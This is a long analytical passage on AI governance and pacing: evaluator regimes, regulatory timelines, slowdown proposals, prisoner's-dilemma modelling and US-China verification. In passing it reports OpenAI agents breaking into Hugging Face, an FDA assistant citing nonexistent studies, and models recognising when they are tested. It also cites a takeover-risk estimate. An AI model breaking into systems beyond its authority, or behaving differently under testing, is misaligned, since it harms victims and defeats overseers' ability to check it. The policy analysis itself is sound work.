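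Choosing a default for AI would be harder than it was for waste. If a missed deadline stopped all new releases, an understaffed agency could halt the industry by accident, and Congress would come under heavy pressure to cancel the default. If companies only had to keep following their own frameworks, they would gain from delay. A reasonable middle course would be to require a test by any qualified outside evaluator until the agency's standards were ready.

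### Anthropic's proposal for outside tests

If a law states the aim and lets licensed auditors choose the tests, the auditors can update the tests without lawmakers rewriting the law. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic proposed such a system and asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal replacement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it called that bill's higher threshold of 10^26 an acceptable start but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. Under the new proposal, a government agency would review the criteria at least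 once a year.

Developers would test for the four dangers in Amodei's June essay: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would publish the results when they release a substantially more capable model, and a wider risk report every six months. The reports would cover any models used internally that were substantially riskier than those on sale. Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, work with the developer's most capable models and publish its own view, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

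Anthropic offers several options for blocking a dangerous model. In the main one, an agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked independence, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent political abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first but allow temporary orders in emergencies.

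This is looser than the aircraft certification that Amodei used as his model. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but Anthropic's recommended provisions don't make a developer wait for the evaluator's approval before each release. A company that releases a new model every two or three months could release two between risk reports.

### Who pays the auditor

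A company that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges this danger, which it calls "evaluator shopping", and suggests several remedies. Evaluators could disclose their funding and investments, and wait before taking a job at a company they had evaluated. Companies could pay into a common fund, and the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Eventually a government agency might do the testing itself.

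Good evidence from another industry supports some of these ideas. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. But testing a frontier model takes more specialised skill than measuring smoke. AI has few qualified evaluators, and many of them have worked with the people they would examine. Random assignment does little to solve either problem.

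A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress left out the strongest safeguards on evaluators. After Politico published the draft in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but they would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

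The draft would also make it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluator. Court review is a sensible protection against a president who wants to punish a particular company. Hashim's complaint about rigidity is harder to answer, because the department could never set standards for evaluators and the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. Any stricter rule would therefore need a new act of Congress.

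In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Cimino also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

The FRONTIER Act does more to keep auditors independent and up to date. Auditors applying for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how their methods will keep pace with new models. They could lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. They could also lose it if a model they had verified turned out to be unsafe and they hadn't warned about it, which gives them a reason not to be lenient.

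### Regulators that use AI

Officials could also move faster by using AI in their own work, and a few have tried. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on a Scottish government consultation about how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult sorted more than 2,000 replies into themes, and its results were close to those of officials who did the same job. This shortens one step in drafting a rule but doesn't speed up the bargaining that often follows.

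The American drug regulator, the FDA, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. The following month, employees told CNN that it sometimes cited studies that didn't exist. Reviewers may approve a drug on invented evidence unless they check every reference, and that checking may leave them with little time saved.

*Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, recommends software that monitors AI systems continuously instead of auditing them periodically. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, which sells such a platform. The paper's main public example is Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit that tests systems for qualities such as robustness and bias. AI Verify suggests that standard tests can work across a country, but it isn't a trial of AI in enforcement. The closest thing to such a trial is probably the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators, who weren't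 regulators, relied on AI agents to read transcripts.

### One capability by two routes

Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe in January 2027, and tests soon show that it can break into hospital networks without human help. How long would the EU take to act against the model?

If no law covered such models, the best guide to how long new rules would take is the 44 months the EU took after ChatGPT's release. The table below splits that period into three steps, counting Parliament's version of June 2023 as the proposal. The EU's timeline is probably somewhat short for a new law, because legislators could add the rules to a bill already under way.

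Under the present law, the duties to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks would already apply if the model's training had used more than 10^25 operations. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers the Commission could use. The Commission would still need to test the model, which might take a month including arranging access, and then build a case. The case would take longer, since the AI Office was still preparing its first formal cases more than four and a half months after Hugging Face announced its break-in. The table's figure of eight months for this step is a rough guess.

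| Step | New statute | Existing trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration to proposal | 6.5 months | – |
| Proposal to final text | 12 months | – |
| Final text to enforcement powers | 25.5 months | – |
| Testing the model | 1 month | 1 month |
| Investigation and order | 8 months | 8 months |
| Total | 53 months | 9 months |

At METR's newer pace, the time horizon of AI agents would double about 12 times by the end of the first route and twice by the end of the second. If the model had used less computation than the threshold, the Commission would first have to designate it based on its capabilities. Lowering the threshold instead would add three to six months for objections, plus the time to draft the change.

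The second route is quick only because legislators had already spent three years on the Act and had anticipated cyberattacks. A danger they hadn't foreseen might well need a new law. Even nine months is a long time when a developer can replace its best model after two or three, so most customers could have moved to a newer model with the same ability by the time the Commission's order arrived. If the law required the test before release, the hospitals would have some protection from the start, but the model would come out later.

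## Slowing AI development so that governance can catch up

Governments can also close the gap by slowing AI development. In the formula 2^(*L*/*d*), faster rulemaking shortens *L*, the time a rule takes, while a slowdown lengthens *d*, the doubling time of AI capability. If the doubling time rose from METR's 131 days to 262, the time horizon of AI agents would grow about 35-fold during the 44 months that the EU took after ChatGPT, instead of about 1,200-fold. A single six-week pause, followed by development at the old pace, would reduce that 1,200-fold growth by only about a fifth.

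People who want a slowdown disagree about who should slow down and what they should limit.

| Who slows down | What they would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own training, releases or use of AI in research | Its staff and any outsiders it invites |
| Several companies by agreement | The rate at which all of them improve their models | Evaluators inside each company |
| All frontier companies in one country | Computing, capability, AI's part in building AI, or risk | Licensed auditors or a government agency, backed by penalties |
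| Companies in several countries | The same, plus computing hidden from inspectors | Inspectors and monitoring hardware that every government trusts |

### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days, the blogger Willison reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

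The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The request was modest, which probably helped the letter attract so many signatures. The letter was hardly a staff revolt, since OpenAI helped to write it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

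Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. The first claim is uncertain. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, writes that most recent outside reports can't rule out a drastic acceleration within one to two years, which is much weaker than expecting one. But the uncertainty is also a reason to build tools for slowing AI down. Rinehart's argument for waiting relies on the value of keeping options open, and a government with no way to slow AI down doesn't have that option.

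### Amodei's measures

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify they are complying.

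The evaluators let companies believe each other's promises, which the second step depends on, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators can look and warn but can't stop a project. They add that bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks, which legislators later made binding.

For the second step, Alaga and Schuett had already proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. This slows companies only when there is a specific problem to fix, but it relies on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

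In November, Amodei turned the steps into principles for a law. According to Parekh's summary, the new parts would require companies to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Testers could block internal training as well as releases. Companies would also have to keep safety and security in line with capability, or stop at set capability thresholds. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban self-improving AI altogether, while Amodei's waiting period would only delay each round of it.

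The effect of the wait depends on how long a round takes. A wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly double the length of a round that takes two and a half months, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, if all progress stopped during the wait. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2027* was widely read in Washington, has gone into much more detail. In early July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, partly through an international agreement. After the open letter, the group spent most of a week drafting measures the United States could take alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options and calls them tentative.

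| Option | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Use all their computing to serve customers | They could prepare training data in advance |
| Computing shares | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with AI that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
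| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level | The estimates are subjective |

Auditors with access to the companies' internal systems would enforce each option, with help from whistleblowers. For the computing shares, the auditors would check that work described as serving customers did serve them, and that the company didn't train on the results.

The 25% for safety would be harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The plan therefore requires companies to publish what they do with that share. A company that secretly used it to improve its models would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could then use. But a company might keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it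 if the arrangement worked.

The rule about older models slows progress most if AI research is accelerating quickly, and hardly at all if it isn't, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have little reason to object. The public would also usually get a model before its developer could use it to build a successor.

The group considers a risk limit the best option in theory, because it would reward companies for choosing safer designs as well as for going slowly. In its example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The group assumes a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control if the companies go at full speed, and about 40% under good regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China. The 40% figure works out to roughly 1% per company per month. The plan calls this enormously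 high, since American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly limit also lets the total risk grow over time. If the companies' risks are independent, a 1% monthly risk at each company adds up to about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30. A slowdown could therefore increase the total risk unless regulators lowered the limit as the process got longer. No one has shown that assessors can distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 0.1% one, and METR's risk report on the companies gave no numerical estimates.

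### Why companies don't slow down alone

The signatories of the July letter said that no company could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure." A game between two firms shows how this could happen. Each firm decides whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is what firm A gets, the second is what firm B gets, and higher is better.

| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
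|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both firms would rather slow down together than race together. But each firm gains a point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses as a comparison.

In this game, firm A would race even if it knew that firm B had slowed down, so evaluators who only share information wouldn't help. A regulator could deter racing with fines if the expected fine exceeded 1. If it caught half of the offenders, each fine would have to be more than 2.

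Now suppose that the firms are more afraid of an accident, and that racing ahead of a slower rival is worth only 2. Neither firm wants to slow down alone, but each now prefers to slow down if the other does. Firm A should slow down if it thinks firm B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Here Amodei's evaluators might be enough, because they could make each firm confident enough that the other will slow down.

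The companies' public statements fit either game, but their investments suggest that the rewards for racing are still large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs better models to sell. Trust alone may not solve the problem, although real companies face this choice many times a year and can punish a rival's broken promise by speeding up again.

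The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't own a share of either firm. The two companies could agree on a pace that suits them both but is too fast for the public, which is a reason to have a government set the limit.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development of Astra.

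On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company could extend the delay if its safety work was unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

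Parekh writes that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and began moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety and security. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model to make later ones more capable. If a round of development takes two and a half months, the wait lengthens it by at most a fifth, and probably much less. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

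Six weeks is a long time between competitors who are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, but it is very short for a government. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the time horizon grows by about 25% in six weeks.

Releases did not visibly slow after the September call. OpenAI introduced an updated Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Release counts are a rough guide, since a company can release many minor versions while holding back a major one. But METR's October assessment, which covered unreleased models, found no slowdown at Anthropic either. Anthropic's pause is too recent to appear in either measure.

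Anthropic's delay doesn't fit the simplest version of the game, in which nobody slows down alone. Investors didn't punish the company for it, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, eleven days after it went public. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the company may have chosen a delay short enough to keep its place. But customers may value a reputation for safety, in which case the 0 in the table is too low. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from safety researchers who were once its closest allies.

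### The United States and China

The same table works for two countries, except that nobody can fine the United States and China for racing, the way a government can fine two companies. Each country can only threaten to speed up again, so it has to be able to see what the other is doing.

The United States also has a lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models' answers and published methods. On this estimate, the United States could slow down alone for a while, watch what China did, and speed up if necessary. By the plan's estimate, slowing down alone would gain at most about a year, compared with years or possibly decades from an international agreement.

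That year is a guess. If the lead is four months, there is much less room for a slowdown, and Axios reports that Chinese open models are closing the gap. But racing may not protect the lead either. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state, so China could obtain a powerful model soon after an American company built it. A company that moved more slowly but had better security might therefore end up further ahead of China.

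Diplomacy has made a little progress. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline gives officials who distrust each other some practice in sharing bad news, though it doesn't limit AI development.

### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent for checks between rivals. The treaty banned a class of land-based missiles and let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them, and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. The two sides eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, while they still had thousands of other nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

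Training a frontier model has some of the features that made those inspections possible. It takes a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project suggests attaching monitoring devices to the networks inside those data centres, or modifying chips so that they can run models but not train them. AI could also do part of the auditing, and the two sides could wipe its memory once it had reported its result, so that it wouldn't retain secrets as a human inspector would.

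Other features make AI harder to inspect than missiles. A missile has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Checking this could expose companies' secrets. Governments can also tamper with monitoring devices in ways that a company probably wouldn't dare. And as training gets more efficient, a hidden data centre that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be large enough in three years.

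Monitoring hardware that both governments would trust doesn't exist yet. The AI Futures Project thinks that if they needed an agreement quickly, each might have to switch off most of its advanced chips because it couldn't prove how they were being used. That requirement would probably prevent an agreement, which is the best argument for the research the July letter asked for. Scientists in both countries can at least work together on such questions. For example, researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to write *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025).

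The missile treaty also shows that verification lasts only as long as political support for it. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* would have the United Nations design AI verification, since more governments would have a stake in the result there, but the United States and China would still have to let the inspectors in.

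### Lost benefits, rivals and power

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI by a year would lead to many deaths.

Advocates reply that a slowdown at the frontier wouldn't take away the models people already have. Under the computing shares, companies would devote at least 70% of their computing to customers, including medical researchers. Hospitals and laboratories haven't made full use of today's models, so for a time they would lose less than the length of the delay suggests.

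A rough calculation shows how the case for delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would end all of it. A year's delay would lose a fiftieth of the total benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. The AI Futures Project expects good regulation to lower that chance by 35 points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should reject the delay, because no policy could lower the risk by two points. The calculation leaves out the deaths a catastrophe would cause, and including them would strengthen the case for delay.

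The objection about rivals is sound for a company or country that slows down for long. A leader that delays briefly loses less of its lead, and a rule that binds every American company prevents domestic rivals from using the delay to catch up. Chinese rivals still could, which is why Amodei combines his plan with tight controls on chip exports.

A president with the power to slow AI down could use it to hold back a critic's company and let a friend's continue. The AI Futures Project concedes that its risk limit is vulnerable to this, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. It considers the computing shares safer, since every company would face the same percentages and any breach would be on record. A slowdown might also benefit established companies, as critics of the September call complained. But Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near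 the frontier, so smaller ones could catch up while the leaders waited. An unrestrained race could concentrate power even more, if one company's AI became good enough at AI research to put that company far ahead of the rest.

The last objection is that people would waste the time gained by a slowdown. Governments never produced the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul, and the EU's standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. In 2023, Amodei dismissed a pause for the same reason.

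He now has an answer for researchers, because current models misbehave in ways they can study. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, in the newsletter thezvi, lists possible projects, including better methods for seeing inside models, more practice for independent auditors, and stronger biosecurity. A slowdown can also depend on results. Having to meet a safety standard before resuming training would give a company a good reason to use the time, which a fixed end date would not. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If checking time didn't fall relative to building time during a slowdown, everyone would know that the time was being wasted.

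### What governments would have to do

Governments have a more ordinary list of tasks than the researchers, and past experience gives some idea of how long each takes.

Auditors would have to inspect the companies during a slowdown. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just to write the rules for licensing auditors, so even a six-month slowdown could end before the first auditor started work. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing the auditors and negotiating their access in advance. It also recommends testing a small version of the computing shares now, with 5% to 20% for safety research, to find problems.

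The auditors would need standards. The EU's code of practice took less than a year to write, so a year's slowdown might be enough to produce something similar. American officials would also need far more money for testing than their centre gets now.

Security could also improve during a slowdown. IFP recommends that American defence, intelligence and testing agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft, and try them out in a government facility. Without that work, an American slowdown might mainly give foreign spies more time to steal the weights.

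A new statute would take longest. The EU took more than two years just to get from final text to enforcement, which is longer than the year for which the United States could probably sustain a slowdown alone. Congress would therefore have to pass the law before the slowdown began. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a simple halt with almost no preparation, though some of its options might need new legislation. After ordering a halt, officials would have to decide when it was safe to lift it, with few auditors and no agreed standards.
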